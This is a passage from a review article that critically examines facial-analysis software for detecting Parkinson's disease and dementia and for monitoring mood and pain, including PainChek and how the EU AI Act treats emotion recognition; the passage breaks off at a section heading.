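The researchers trained the classifier on people filmed at home, mostly in the United States, and at a Parkinson's care facility in Ohio. They split these people into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Then they tried the classifier on two groups from elsewhere, a clinic in Rochester and people filmed at home in Bangladesh. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The last column gives the accuracy of a program that ignores the video and always gives the commoner answer:

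| Test group | People (with Parkinson's) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training videos | 827 (195) | 87.9% | 76.8% | 91.4% | 76% |
| Rochester clinic | 75 (47) | 79.6% | 84.9% | 71.2% | 63% |
| Homes in Bangladesh | 149 (14) | 84.8% | 71.1% | 86.3% | 91% |

In Bangladesh, the software was less accurate than calling everybody healthy would have been. But it found about ten of the 14 patients, and calling everybody healthy would have found none, so accuracy is a poor measure when few people are ill. The same team later published the work in a medical journal as *AI-Enabled Parkinson's Disease Screening Using Smile Videos* (Adnan, Islam and colleagues, 2025). For that version, *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* (Chunga, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 80.3%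 and 85.3% on outside data, almost the same as for the earlier version.

The accuracy figure for the main result is misleading because where people were filmed largely predicted whether they were ill. Of the 142 people filmed at the care facility, 118 were patients and 24 were their caregivers. Of the 693 people filmed at home, only 77 were patients. A rule based only on location, calling everyone at the facility ill and everyone at home healthy, would have been right for 734 of 835 people, or 88%.

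The software cannot have relied entirely on where people were recorded, because its inputs were facial measurements and it also worked in Rochester. But lighting, camera height and help from staff can all shift such measurements. In the Rochester clinic, where staff supervised some of the recordings, the software wrongly flagged 29% of the people without the disease, compared with 9% in the main test. This would be expected if the software had partly learned how faces look in an institution, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the Rochester group included only 28 people without the disease.

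Age may also have affected the results. Only four of the 143 people under 40 had Parkinson's disease, and the researchers accept that their software may have recognised some people as healthy because they looked young. It made more mistakes on older people, the group a screening programme would test.

Using all three expressions together raised accuracy slightly in the main test, to 89.5%, but lowered it to 71.7% in the Rochester clinic. The extra measurements had apparently helped the classifier fit peculiarities of the training videos.

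Some smaller studies report almost perfect results, which deserve more suspicion. *A novel multimodal AI framework for early diagnosis of idiopathic Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes one with 95 patients, in which a network trained partly on computer-generated expressions detected the disease with 100% accuracy but named the expressions correctly only 70% of the time. Adnan and colleagues describe another, with 47 patients and 39 healthy people, in which the model identified every patient, and they suspect it had fitted its small dataset too closely. Since about a third of patients in some samples have a normal-looking face, a perfect score from the face alone is hard to believe.

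### Closer comparisons

A fairer test compares patients with healthy people of the same age, filmed in the same way. For *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, researchers in Prague filmed 91 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken medication and 75 healthy people of similar age and sex. Everyone talked freely instead of posing expressions. The software measured movement in areas such as the forehead, eyebrows, mouth and jaw, and separated the groups with an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78%.

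In the Prague study, when the researchers set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of healthy people crossed it, the software found reduced facial movement in only 57% of the patients. Many of the others probably had faces that still moved normally, and facial analysis cannot detect Parkinson's disease before it affects the face.

To get more information from each face, Koyak and colleagues in Bonn recorded 34 patients and 36 healthy people with an iPad whose depth sensor maps the face in three dimensions. An animated mask demonstrated 52 separate movements, such as lowering the lip or raising a brow, and the participants copied them. The instructions named movements rather than emotions, so trouble recognising emotion mattered less. The software scored each movement from 0 to 1 relative to the person's own neutral face. From these scores the researchers derived 261 measurements, including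 the differences between the left and right sides and the products of pairs of movement scores.

They trained eight kinds of classifier on these measurements, and on smaller sets for comparison:

| What the classifier received | Best AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 261 measurements | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Size of movement only | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| Age and sex only | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
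| OpenFace action units | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.58 |

Koyak and colleagues conclude that asymmetry and combinations of movements carry information beyond the size of each movement. They may be right, but the first two intervals overlap so much that a study of 70 people is too small to settle the question. The figures are also the best of eight attempts, and with all 261 measurements the weakest classifier reached only 0.65. The researchers also chose which movements to multiply together by comparing all 70 people, including those on whom they later tested the classifiers, which may have raised the top figure a little.

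Predictions from age and sex alone were better than guessing partly because 71% of the patients were men, compared with 47% of the healthy group. The researchers adjusted the facial measurements for age and sex, so this difference does not explain the higher figure. Few studies report how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis, and without that comparison a reader cannot tell how much of a result comes from the face.

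OpenFace did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence against it, because it had to work from the single frames in which the iPad software judged each movement to be strongest. The smile-video study used OpenFace on whole recordings and obtained useful results. So did Jaratsaeng, Techasen and colleagues (2026) in *Parkinson's disease assessment with selfie video via feature engineering and explainable AI*. They filmed 20 patients and 20 healthy people in Thailand with a phone, and their best classifier was right 77% of the time. However, they tried 60 combinations of classifier, type of clip and way of choosing frames, and with 40 people the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. They write that this accuracy is not yet enough to replace a clinical evaluation.

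### Software against neurologists

Developers often compare their software with doctors. Adnan and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 73.8% for doctors who are not specialists in movement disorders, 79.6% for specialists at the first visit and 83.9% for specialists after follow-up, and they call their own 79.6% to 87.9% comparable. But the tasks differ. Doctors diagnose people who come to them with symptoms, many of whom have another illness that resembles Parkinson's disease, while the software separated patients from mostly healthy people.

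Abrami, Gunzler and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease*, compared how well a neural network and two neurologists could distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from others in the same videos. They trained the network on YouTube interviews with people who said they had the disease, and on a public collection of YouTube clips of other people. They then tested it on 54 further videos, half of which showed people with the disease. The network reached an AUC of 0.71. The neurologists, who scored each face on the usual clinical scale, reached 0.64 and 0.79, and the average of their scores reached 0.75.

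The software therefore did about as well as a neurologist who can only watch a video, and the two neurologists differed more from each other than the software did from their average. Neither did well enough to make a diagnosis. Nine of the 27 people without Parkinson's disease had another condition, including depression in four, bipolar disorder in one and schizophrenia in one. This made the test harder than most and more like diagnosis in a clinic.

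The network also classified seven interviews with the actor Alan Alda, who learned in 2014 that he had Parkinson's disease. It labelled the four earlier interviews as healthy and the three later ones as Parkinson's. But Alda was 38 in the first interview and 83 in the last, and the training videos of patients showed middle-aged and older people, so the network could have been responding to his age.

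Abrami's team then tested whether the software could detect when a patient's medication was working. They filmed 35 patients on and off levodopa during a clinic visit of about half an hour, which included walking and finger tapping. The software scored facial stiffness higher off levodopa in 22 patients (63%), whereas the neurologist did so in only 16 (46%).

That contrast overstates the software's advantage. Tossing a coin would give about 17 or 18 correct answers out of 35, and 22 or more about 9% of the time. The neurologist could give only whole-number scores, so many patients must have received the same score in both states, and the comparison counted every tie as a failure. On the interviews alone, the software was right for 18 of the 33 patients who completed them in both states. By another measure, the drug changed the neurologist's ratings more than the software's. The neurologist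 rated 29 interviews as abnormal in the off state and 23 in the on state, while the software flagged 25 and 22.

The stronger argument for software is that it can measure small differences. It can rank the 17 patients in Bonn who all had a clinical score of 2, and it applies the same rule every time. In Prague, the software detected reduced movement in 26 patients whose faces a human rater had judged normal. It also missed 15 whom the rater had identified, so it supplemented the rater's judgement more than it replaced it.

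Software's finer measurement of facial expression has so far done little to improve detection of Parkinson's disease. The clinician in Bonn scored facial expression as 0 in all 36 healthy people and higher in 22 of the 34 patients. If ties count as half, those ratings have an AUC of 22/34 + ½ × 12/34 = 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the software. However, the clinician knew who was a patient, which probably helped.

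### Dementia

Bergamasco and colleagues, in Turin, tested whether dementia can be detected from the face. They showed 28 pairs of pictures and sounds to 28 healthy people, 26 with mild cognitive impairment and 10 with dementia. Two neural networks trained on AffectNet estimated valence and arousal in each video frame of a participant's face, and a classifier used the whole series of values to assign the person to a group. The diagnoses were unusually reliable because doctors had supported them with brain scans and spinal fluid tests.

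The best classifier for distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people was right 73.6% of the time. But 28 of the 38 people were healthy, so always answering "healthy" would have been right 73.7% of the time. The published figures suggest that the classifier did that. The researchers divided the 38 people into five parts with similar proportions of patients. Three parts would contain six healthy people and two patients, and the other two would contain five healthy people and two patients. Always answering "healthy" would be right 75% of the time in the first three and 71.4% in the other two, which averages 73.6%, the same as the classifier's accuracy.

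The researchers also report an F1 score of 0.424. A program that never detects dementia would get the same score to three decimal places, averaging 0 on the patients and about 0.85 on the healthy people. Bergamasco and colleagues mention a tendency to misclassify the people with dementia and attribute it to the small and uneven groups, but it seems more likely that the classifier did not identify any of them.

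The result for mild cognitive impairment is better, with an accuracy of 76.0% against 52% for always answering "healthy". But the groups differed in age, with the healthy people averaging 58.8 years and those with mild impairment 68.2. If the ages in each group followed a bell curve, a rule that called everyone over 64 impaired would be right about 73% of the time. The people with dementia averaged 72.9 years, and a similar rule with a higher cut-off would separate them from the healthy group with about 90% accuracy, much better than the software did.

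Bergamasco and colleagues also tried to distinguish the 17 people whose impairment came from Alzheimer's disease from 19 with other causes, which is closer to what a memory clinic needs. Their three classifiers were right 75.4%, 64.3% and 58.6% of the time. With only 36 people, the best result could easily be due to chance, and Jiang and colleagues could not tell the causes of impairment apart in their much larger tablet study. The comparison group also included people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect how ill people were rather than which disease they had.

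### When most of the people tested are healthy

Developers make a reasonable case for screening with smile videos. Recording one takes only a webcam and a few minutes, and many places have few specialists. Adnan and colleagues cite a study in Mississippi in which up to 40% of people with Parkinson's disease had no diagnosis, and note that ten African countries had no neurologists. By the time the typical symptoms appear, patients have lost about 60% of the dopamine cells in the substantia nigra. The researchers imagine a phone app that, with the user's consent, monitors changes in expression and suggests a visit to a doctor.

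Whether this would work depends largely on how many of the people tested are ill. Suppose that 10,000 people record a smile, that 1% of them have Parkinson's disease, and that the software performs as it did in its main test, with a sensitivity of 76.8% and a specificity of 91.4%:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Parkinson's disease | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 851 | 9,049 | 9,900 |
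| Total | 928 | 9,072 | 10,000 |

Of the 928 people whom the software flags, 77 have the disease, which is about 8%. In the study itself 73% of flagged people had it, because nearly a quarter of the participants were patients. In Bangladesh, where 9.4% were, the figure was already down to 36%. The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are ill = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

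Here p is the share of all tested people who are ill. Assuming 1% suits a programme limited to older people. Worldwide, only about 0.15% of people (11.8 million) have Parkinson's disease, and at that rate barely 1% of flagged people would be ill. At a prevalence of 1%, the software would have to cut its false alarms from 8.6% of healthy people to about 0.8% for half of the people it flagged to have the disease.

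A flag that raises the chance of illness from 1% to 8% can be useful if the next test is easy to provide. For Parkinson's disease, the next test is usually an examination by a neurologist, and Bangladesh had 86 neurologists in 2014. If a million people there recorded a smile and 1% of them were ill, the software would flag about 143,000 people, or about 1,660 per neurologist, assuming it performed as it had in the Bangladeshi homes. This kind of screening would create the most work per specialist where specialists are scarcest. Family doctors or nurses could examine flagged people first, but the researchers have not tested this.

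An early diagnosis also has to be useful. Koyak and colleagues write that drugs meant to slow the disease have repeatedly failed in trials. People who learn of the illness sooner can start treating their symptoms and explain to their family why their face is still, but hundreds of healthy people would worry about a disease they do not have.

### Telling one illness from another

People come to a clinic because something is wrong, and the doctor has to work out which illness they have. The doctor rarely needs a camera to tell that they are ill. Reduced facial expression has several possible causes. *Hypomimia in Parkinson's Disease* notes that it occurs in dementia and depression as well as Parkinson's. Antipsychotic drugs can stiffen the face, and schizophrenia and autism can make it less expressive.

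The study by Cannavacciuolo and colleagues suggests that a still face is much less useful for telling Parkinson's disease from Alzheimer's disease than for telling it from good health. The neurologists' combined scores indicated reduced expression in 19 of the 24 people with Parkinson's disease, 14 of the 24 with Alzheimer's disease and 6 of the 24 healthy people. A doctor who diagnosed Parkinson's disease whenever the face was still would be right for 37 of the 48 people (77%) in the Parkinson's and healthy groups, but for only 29 of the 48 (60%) in the Parkinson's and Alzheimer's groups. Guessing would be right for about half.

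Performance dropped similarly in the FaceReader study of psychotic disorders, which distinguished people with schizophrenia from people with other psychotic disorders much less well than from people without psychosis.

Most researchers in this field exclude people who would make diagnosis difficult. Koyak and colleagues excluded anyone with major depression, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and patients with the rarer brain diseases that resemble Parkinson's. They did not systematically check the remaining participants for milder depression or apathy, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The Prague researchers removed five patients with moderate depression. They believe that depression would not make their software less reliable, but they cannot show this from a study that excluded such patients.

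These exclusions make sense in early research. If the aim is to find out how Parkinson's disease alone changes the face, including patients who are also severely depressed makes it harder to tell which condition caused a change. However, the resulting accuracy applies only to distinguishing people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people.

In the Bonn study, the outer eyebrows of people with Parkinson's disease sat slightly higher at rest than those of healthy people. Raised brows are also a recognised sign of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer disease that doctors can mistake for Parkinson's. The researchers excluded people with that disease, so a classifier trained on the study's data to treat raised brows as a sign of Parkinson's might misdiagnose people with the palsy with high confidence.

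Depression also complicates dementia research. Bergamasco and colleagues describe a study of 95 people in which software used faces and speech to tell mild cognitive impairment from dementia. Its accuracy was 76%, rising to 88% when the researchers excluded people with depression and anxiety. Memory clinics cannot exclude these patients, because doctors there often have to decide whether forgetfulness comes from dementia, depression or both.

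The diagnoses used to train the software are also imperfect. *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease* (di Biase, Pecoraro and Bugamelli, 2025) puts the rate of diagnostic error at about 20% even in specialised centres. If the software is right and the doctor's diagnosis is wrong, the software's answer is counted as an error. Confirming diagnoses with brain scans or spinal fluid tests, as was done in Prague and Turin, reduces this problem.

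A more useful study would film everyone family doctors refer with a possible movement or memory problem, before they are diagnosed, and follow them until the diagnosis is reasonably certain. The researchers would report how often the software was right for each cause, including depression and the effects of drugs. They would also compare the doctors' first opinions with and without the software's result. Measuring the face is useful only if it improves on the diagnosis a neurologist would reach from a full examination.

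## Monitoring patients and making care decisions

Doctors usually diagnose an illness once, but carers decide every day whether a patient needs a painkiller, a different activity or company. Developers want cameras to help with these repeated decisions. So far only pain scoring with a phone app is in routine use:

| Use | Status in late 2026 | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating behavioural symptoms in a dementia day centre | Research at one centre | 23 |
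| Scoring mood during rehabilitation | Research at one hospital | 30 |
| Screening for apathy with a virtual interviewer | In development | No results reported |
| Tracking hypomimia with a camera on a cap | Trial of comfort and recording quality | 50 |
| Monitoring pain automatically by video | On trial in four nursing homes | 65 in an earlier live test |
| Scoring pain with a phone app | Deployed in several countries | 89,230 |

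### Behavioural symptoms in a day centre

Most people with dementia become agitated, depressed, apathetic or deluded at some point. Staff usually measure these symptoms by interviewing a carer with the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, which takes time and depends on the carer's memory. *Predicting neuropsychiatric symptoms of persons with dementia in a day care center* describes how a team in Taipei tried to estimate the score from video instead. The team filmed 23 people during their ordinary activities and used software to label their faces angry, sad, neutral or happy. The team then compared each of 38 interview scores with the labels from the seven days before that interview.

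People whose faces the software more often labelled sad or angry had worse symptoms (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was 0.93 for sadness alone, 0.77 for anger and 0.83 for the number of switches between expressions. The 0.98 correlation is hard to believe, because interview scores vary with who answers and what they remember. When the researchers combined several measures and tested them by splitting the data by patient, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.83. Even that may be too high, because they had chosen the measures using the same 23 people.

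With 23 people, a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.64 to 0.93. It also depends heavily on the five people who scored 25 or more; eleven of the others scored 0. In the published individual scores, the estimates correlate with the real scores at 0.95, but at only 0.69 without those five. The software could therefore tell severely affected people from unaffected ones, which the staff could presumably do already. It was less reliable for people in between, and gave one person with a score of 8 an estimate of 25. Still, its average error was 4.3 points, compared with about 10 if everybody had been given the middle score.

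The study also does not show that software can detect symptoms early. The interview covered the past month and the video the past week, so the software estimated symptoms that carers had already noticed. The paper's table of symptoms may also be unreliable, because it lists euphoria in all 23 people, which cannot be right if 11 had no symptoms. Three of the nine researchers worked for the computer company Acer, which helped develop the software.

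### Mood during rehabilitation

In *Exploring emotion recognition in patients with mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's dementia*, Kamiya, Osawa and colleagues (2025) filmed 14 people with mild cognitive impairment and 16 with Alzheimer's dementia at a hospital in Obu, Japan. The patients did aerobic exercise, memory and attention tasks, handicrafts, and "dual tasks" in which they stepped to a rhythm while answering questions. Software scored seven emotions, and afterwards the patients rated each activity from 0 (extremely boring) to 10 (extremely fun).

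The software could analyse only 47% to 54% of the frames. Patients moved about or looked down at their work, and they wore transparent masks because of COVID-19. The researchers also left out every moment in which the face was mostly neutral, so the scores cover only the more expressive moments in the frames the software could analyse.

People with Alzheimer's dementia scored higher than the other group for fear and surprise during the dual tasks, and lower for joy during handicrafts. Kamiya's team made 28 such comparisons (seven emotions in four activities), and one or two would be significant by chance alone. The patients may well have feared falling, as the team suggests, but people who answer questions aloud while stepping also open their mouths and raise their eyebrows, which could raise the scores for fear and surprise.

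However, the patients themselves rated handicrafts highly. People with Alzheimer's dementia gave them 8.5 out of 10 for fun, and people with mild impairment gave them 8.6. The software's joy score did not correlate with the fun rating in any activity. Kamiya and colleagues doubt the ratings because nearly all of them were high and patients gave them after the session, when some may have forgotten how they had felt. That doubt is reasonable, but it does not show that the software's scores are accurate. The researchers propose using the scores to choose activities and adjust their difficulty, which might lead a therapist to take handicrafts away from patients who say they enjoy them.

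### Virtual interviewers and wearable cameras

A team at Texas A&M University is building a "digital human", an on-screen figure that asks patients questions about apathy. The system will combine their facial expressions, response times and bodily signals into a single apathy score. According to Texas A&M's *Digital human could allow for better early dementia detection* (2026), the purpose is to find people at risk of dementia before their memory fails. The announcement gives no accuracy results.

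Mark Benden, who leads the project, argues that poor recall and the wording of questions weaken existing questionnaires. But to show that a new score measures apathy, the team has to compare it with another measure, and the obvious choices are those questionnaires and clinicians' judgement. The test should also include people with Parkinson's disease or depression and people taking antipsychotics, whose faces may be just as still.

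Other researchers rely less on the face. In *Could computer vision help spot dementia early?*, Weiler (2026) interviews Ehsan Adeli, a psychiatry professor at Stanford University. His team wants to use everyday cameras, sensors and voice assistants to track how people walk, gesture and spend their time. This approach is also still being researched. It might suit people whose faces move little, although Parkinson's disease affects walking and gestures as well.

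*From Prototype to Clinical Workflow* (Wiederhold, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseball cap with a small camera attached to the brim to record hypomimia. In Hamburg, 50 patients wore the cap in hospital during the standard examination, first without levodopa and then after a dose. Because the camera moves with the head, the software found a face in 95.4% of frames. On average, patients rated the cap's ease of use at 80 out of 100. An earlier version, which 15 of them had tried, scored 45, and patients complained that it pressed on the forehead and looked technical.

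The Hamburg team has not yet tested whether the recordings agree with neurologists' ratings or change when levodopa takes effect. The camera takes about five pictures a second, so it can miss blinks, which become rarer early in the disease. The study also left out people with signs of dementia. If the recordings prove accurate, a neurologist could see when a dose wears off and adjust its timing without guessing the patient's mood.

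### How pain software works

Pain detection comes closest to a treatment decision, because a high score can lead to a painkiller within minutes. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) reports that up to 57% of people with dementia who go into hospital unexpectedly are in pain. Many of them cannot say so.

Pain is also a better target for software than mood. Sampson and colleagues cite research in which the facial expression of pain was fairly consistent across painful conditions and distinguishable from expressions of other negative emotions. People with dementia often show pain on their faces more strongly than healthy people do, perhaps because they restrain their reactions less.

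Rezaei and colleagues used the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index, which adds up the strength of facial movements. PainChek, an Australian phone app, instead scans the face for three seconds and checks whether each of nine facial features of pain is present. A strong grimace and a weak one therefore get the same facial score if the app detects the same features in both.

The person using the app then answers 33 yes-or-no questions on the patient's voice (nine), movement (seven), behaviour (seven), activity (four) and body (six). Each "yes" adds one point and the face adds up to nine, so the maximum is 42. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain. Facial features alone therefore cannot indicate more than mild pain. The assessment takes about a minute.

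PainChek is used on a far larger scale than any other tool in this field. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* analyses 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between February 2018 and June 2023. Nearly 15,000 staff members made the assessments after two hours of training on the app.

### What regulators have cleared

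In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised the adult version of PainChek for non-verbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Only trained health professionals may use it, and only alongside other clinical information. The FDA warns that a pain score that is too high can lead to inappropriate treatment, and one that is too low can leave pain untreated. It also requires the company to name groups of people for whom the software may not work as expected.

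The decision created a new class of device, pain assessment software for adults who cannot communicate. PainChek's *PCK Quarterly update* (2025) describes it as opening the way to more than 3 million long-term care beds.

Other countries had cleared the app earlier, including Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore. The Australian Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025) allows the company to advertise the app for a wider group, covering people with dementia "and other communication disorders" in nursing homes and other healthcare settings.

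### How accurate it is in dementia

The main US study took place in five nursing homes. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time without seeing each other's results, one with PainChek and the other with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six signs of pain from 0 to 3. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* gives the results for 103 residents. The last column shows how often a second PainChek assessment gave the same category as the first:

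| Pain on the Abbey scale | PainChek gave the same category | Study's target | Same category on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | Met | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | Missed | 56% |
| Moderate | 75.0% | Met | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | Met | 25% |

The target for mild pain was stricter than those for moderate and severe pain. For mild pain, the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 73%, and it was 62%. For moderate and severe pain, only the estimate itself had to exceed 73%. The lower ends of their intervals were 65% and 67%, so both would have failed under the rule for mild pain. The company acknowledges that few residents had severe pain and that the app's ability to assess it is uncertain.

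PainChek may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because Abbey scores also contain errors. In the same study, repeated Abbey scores agreed less well with each other than repeated PainChek scores did (0.59 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study, also compared PainChek with the Abbey scale. Its 302 pairs of assessments came from only 22 residents.

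Sampson and colleagues tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals, alongside the Abbey scale and PAINAD, an observation scale that covers breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and whether the person can be comforted. When patients were at rest, PainChek indicated pain in 14% of assessments, PAINAD in 40% and the Abbey scale in 43%. Either PainChek missed a lot of pain or the other two mistook other discomfort for pain. It is unclear which, because the study did not have the patients' own reports.

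Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same category 78% of the time, but they chose "no pain" so often that random choices in the same proportions would have matched about 75% of the time. The researchers prefer another statistic, designed for such lopsided data, which indicates substantial agreement. Both results suggest that the app is better at confirming the absence of pain than at grading its severity in people at rest. Its scores correlated more strongly with PAINAD's after patients had moved, for example from bed to chair (0.79), than at rest (0.53). A carer who wants to know whether a resident's hip hurts should therefore assess her as she stands up, not while she is sitting.

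Video systems could do some of this monitoring. Taati and colleagues report that researchers are evaluating the pain-detecting network built by Rezaei's team in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, Canada, after a live test on 65 older people without cognitive impairment. The network could alert staff to a resident's pain when nobody else is in the room. On computer-generated portraits, it was worse at recognising pain in older faces than in young ones (an AUC of 0.66 against 0.73) and worse in men than in women (0.67 against 0.75). If the same holds for real residents, men would be more likely than women to have to wait for help.

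### Pain in people who also have Parkinson's disease

None of these studies tested pain software specifically in people with both dementia and Parkinson's disease. The main US study excluded anyone who was partly or completely unable to show facial expressions. The London study accepted dementia of any cause, so some of its patients may have had Parkinson's disease, but it has no separate results for them. Taati and colleagues still want to add faces affected by Parkinson's disease, among other examples, to their training pictures.

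The US edition of PainChek's *Introduction* tells staff not to use the automated facial analysis on people whose expression is limited by conditions such as Parkinson's disease, stroke or facial palsy. It gives the same instruction for people with schizophrenia, severe depression or anxiety disorders, because the illness or its treatment may alter their expressions. The Australian edition lists the same conditions under the milder heading of "precautions".

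A still face lowers the score without lowering the pain. The table follows one person with the same pain under three conditions, using invented but possible scores:

| Points | Expressive face | Still face | Still face and weak voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (up to 9) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice (up to 9) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Movement, behaviour, activity and body (up to 24) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 6 |
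| Result | Moderate pain | Mild pain | No pain |

Leaving out the facial scan solves the problem only if someone scores the face in another way or lowers the thresholds. Paper scales have the same weakness. On PAINAD, facial expression contributes up to two of the ten points, and a total of two already counts as pain, so a masked face can keep the score of a patient in pain below the threshold.

### When the reading is wrong

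Suppose software labels a resident's resting face as sad, as networks trained on typical faces often do with older people. Staff note that she has seemed low for a week, and a doctor who sees her for ten minutes prescribes an antidepressant. If her real problem is apathy, the drug may make it worse. If the software instead labels her angry or agitated, the doctor might prescribe a sedative or an antipsychotic. Sedatives make falls more likely, and antipsychotics raise the risk of death in older people with dementia.

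These drugs can also hide the mistake, because drowsiness reduces facial movement and antipsychotics can stiffen the face. The next recording would then contain fewer "angry" frames, and staff could conclude that the drug had worked.

Software can also miss real distress. If it labels a man with hypomimia neutral, his carers may stop asking whether he is depressed. If it misses pain in a person who can't speak, the pain may go on for months. Pain can make people with dementia agitated, aggressive or unwilling to accept care, so staff who overlook it may think the behaviour itself needs treating. The person may then be given an antipsychotic, as can happen when software falsely detects distress. The day-centre software carries this risk, because its total score does not distinguish a man who is angry because his knee hurts from one who is angry because of a delusion.

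Staff can limit the harm from mistaken readings by requiring stronger evidence for riskier responses. A doubtful reading is enough reason to ask a question, check for a tight shoe or offer a heat pack, but a poor reason to start an antipsychotic. Under PainChek's guidance, staff similarly try an intervention such as medication, a heat pack or massage, assess the person again, and consult the doctor if the score has not improved.

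The second assessment can mislead staff into crediting the massage when a score has fallen only because the measurement varies. In the US study, only 56% of people whom the app first rated as having mild pain got the same rating on a repeat. Assessing people several times before and after treatment, always during the same movement, would reduce this problem.

The validation studies compare one score with another. None tracked what staff did with a score, whether residents received the right drugs as a result, or whether they had less pain. The Taipei team writes that it still has to develop a way to plan care from its results. A direct test would randomly assign nursing homes to use the software or not, then compare pain, falls and prescriptions of sedatives and antipsychotics.

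### Other ways to learn how a patient feels

The simplest way to learn how a patient feels is to ask, at the time if the patient has a poor memory. A nurse can ask "Does it hurt now?" while turning a patient in bed, and a therapist can ask about handicrafts during the session. Of the 62 London patients whose dementia severity Sampson's team recorded, 24 had mild or very mild dementia, and many of these could probably have answered such a question, although the team considered self-report impossible in its patients. Only one of the 63 patients gave their own consent to take part, but understanding a research project is much harder than saying whether a leg hurts.

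People with Parkinson's disease but no dementia could answer short questions on a phone about how they feel several times a day and note when they took their levodopa. A neurologist could compare the answers with recordings from a device like the Hamburg cap. If a patient's face moves less every afternoon while he reports feeling well, the dose may be wearing off. If his mood drops too, the neurologist should also ask about depression.

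When a patient cannot answer, the next best source is someone who knows them. The Canadian health technology reviewers Brett and Severn recommend involving a family member or carer in assessing pain, because people show pain in different ways, such as groaning or no longer humming. Hospital staff often don't know how a particular patient shows pain. Six of PainChek's questions, such as those about altered sleep and routines, require someone who has known the patient for a week. When Sampson and colleagues left these questions out, the two raters' total scores agreed slightly better (a correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.71), probably because the raters no longer had to rely on second-hand information.

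Carers can also misread masked faces, even when they know the person well, and exhausted carers may rate a person's symptoms as worse than they are. A scale with fixed items helps because each observer has to look for the same signs. Brett and Severn report that Canadian guidance recommends PAINAD, the Abbey scale and PACSLAC, a checklist of pain behaviours.

Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia often flatten both facial expression and tone of voice. A program that combines the two may therefore make the same mistake with each and report the result with more confidence. The patient's words are more useful, because a man can say that he enjoyed his daughter's visit even if his voice is flat.

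When a person can no longer speak, their response to comfort can help carers judge whether they are in pain. The PAINAD pain scale includes an item on whether a voice or a touch calms the person. Sampson and colleagues note that some researchers find this item hard to interpret, since a person in pain may calm down briefly when someone holds their hand. A carer can learn more by changing the person's chair or the timing of their painkiller and watching for a pattern over several days.

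## Rules on reading patients' emotions by machine

European law, like researchers, distinguishes between measuring a face and inferring a feeling from it. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has special rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This data includes facial images, voices and ways of walking, even when nobody uses them to identify the person. Software that infers a patient's mood from a written diary is not covered, because written text is not biometric data.

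The Act's introductory text lists happiness, sadness, anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions or movements, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), observing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

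### Pain, hypomimia and low mood

The table applies this boundary to the kinds of software that researchers have built for patients:

| What the software reports | Emotion recognition? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | No | Pain is a physical state |
| Hypomimia | Probably not | The score describes movement |
| Parkinson's disease, from a smile | Probably not | The software identifies an illness |
| Blunted affect | Depends on the method | It may measure movement or name emotions |
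| Apathy | Unclear | Apathy includes a loss of feeling |
| Depression | Probably | The Commission treats it as such |
| Low mood | Yes | Sadness is on the Act's list |

A hypomimia score may record movements that are not "obvious" because they are too slight for a neurologist to see, but it should still fall outside the definition, which covers only systems whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions. If the maker has the system also tell carers that the patient seems unhappy, the same measurements become emotion recognition. Calling the result an "attitude" would not change this, because the Commission counts an angry attitude as an emotion.

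The guidelines are less consistent about depression. They state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, yet they list detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition and treat software that detects it in the workplace as banned. The Taipei day-centre software is probably covered too, since it labels faces sad or angry as a step in estimating symptoms. Splitting such a program in two would not exempt it, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts components that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

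### The ban at work and in education

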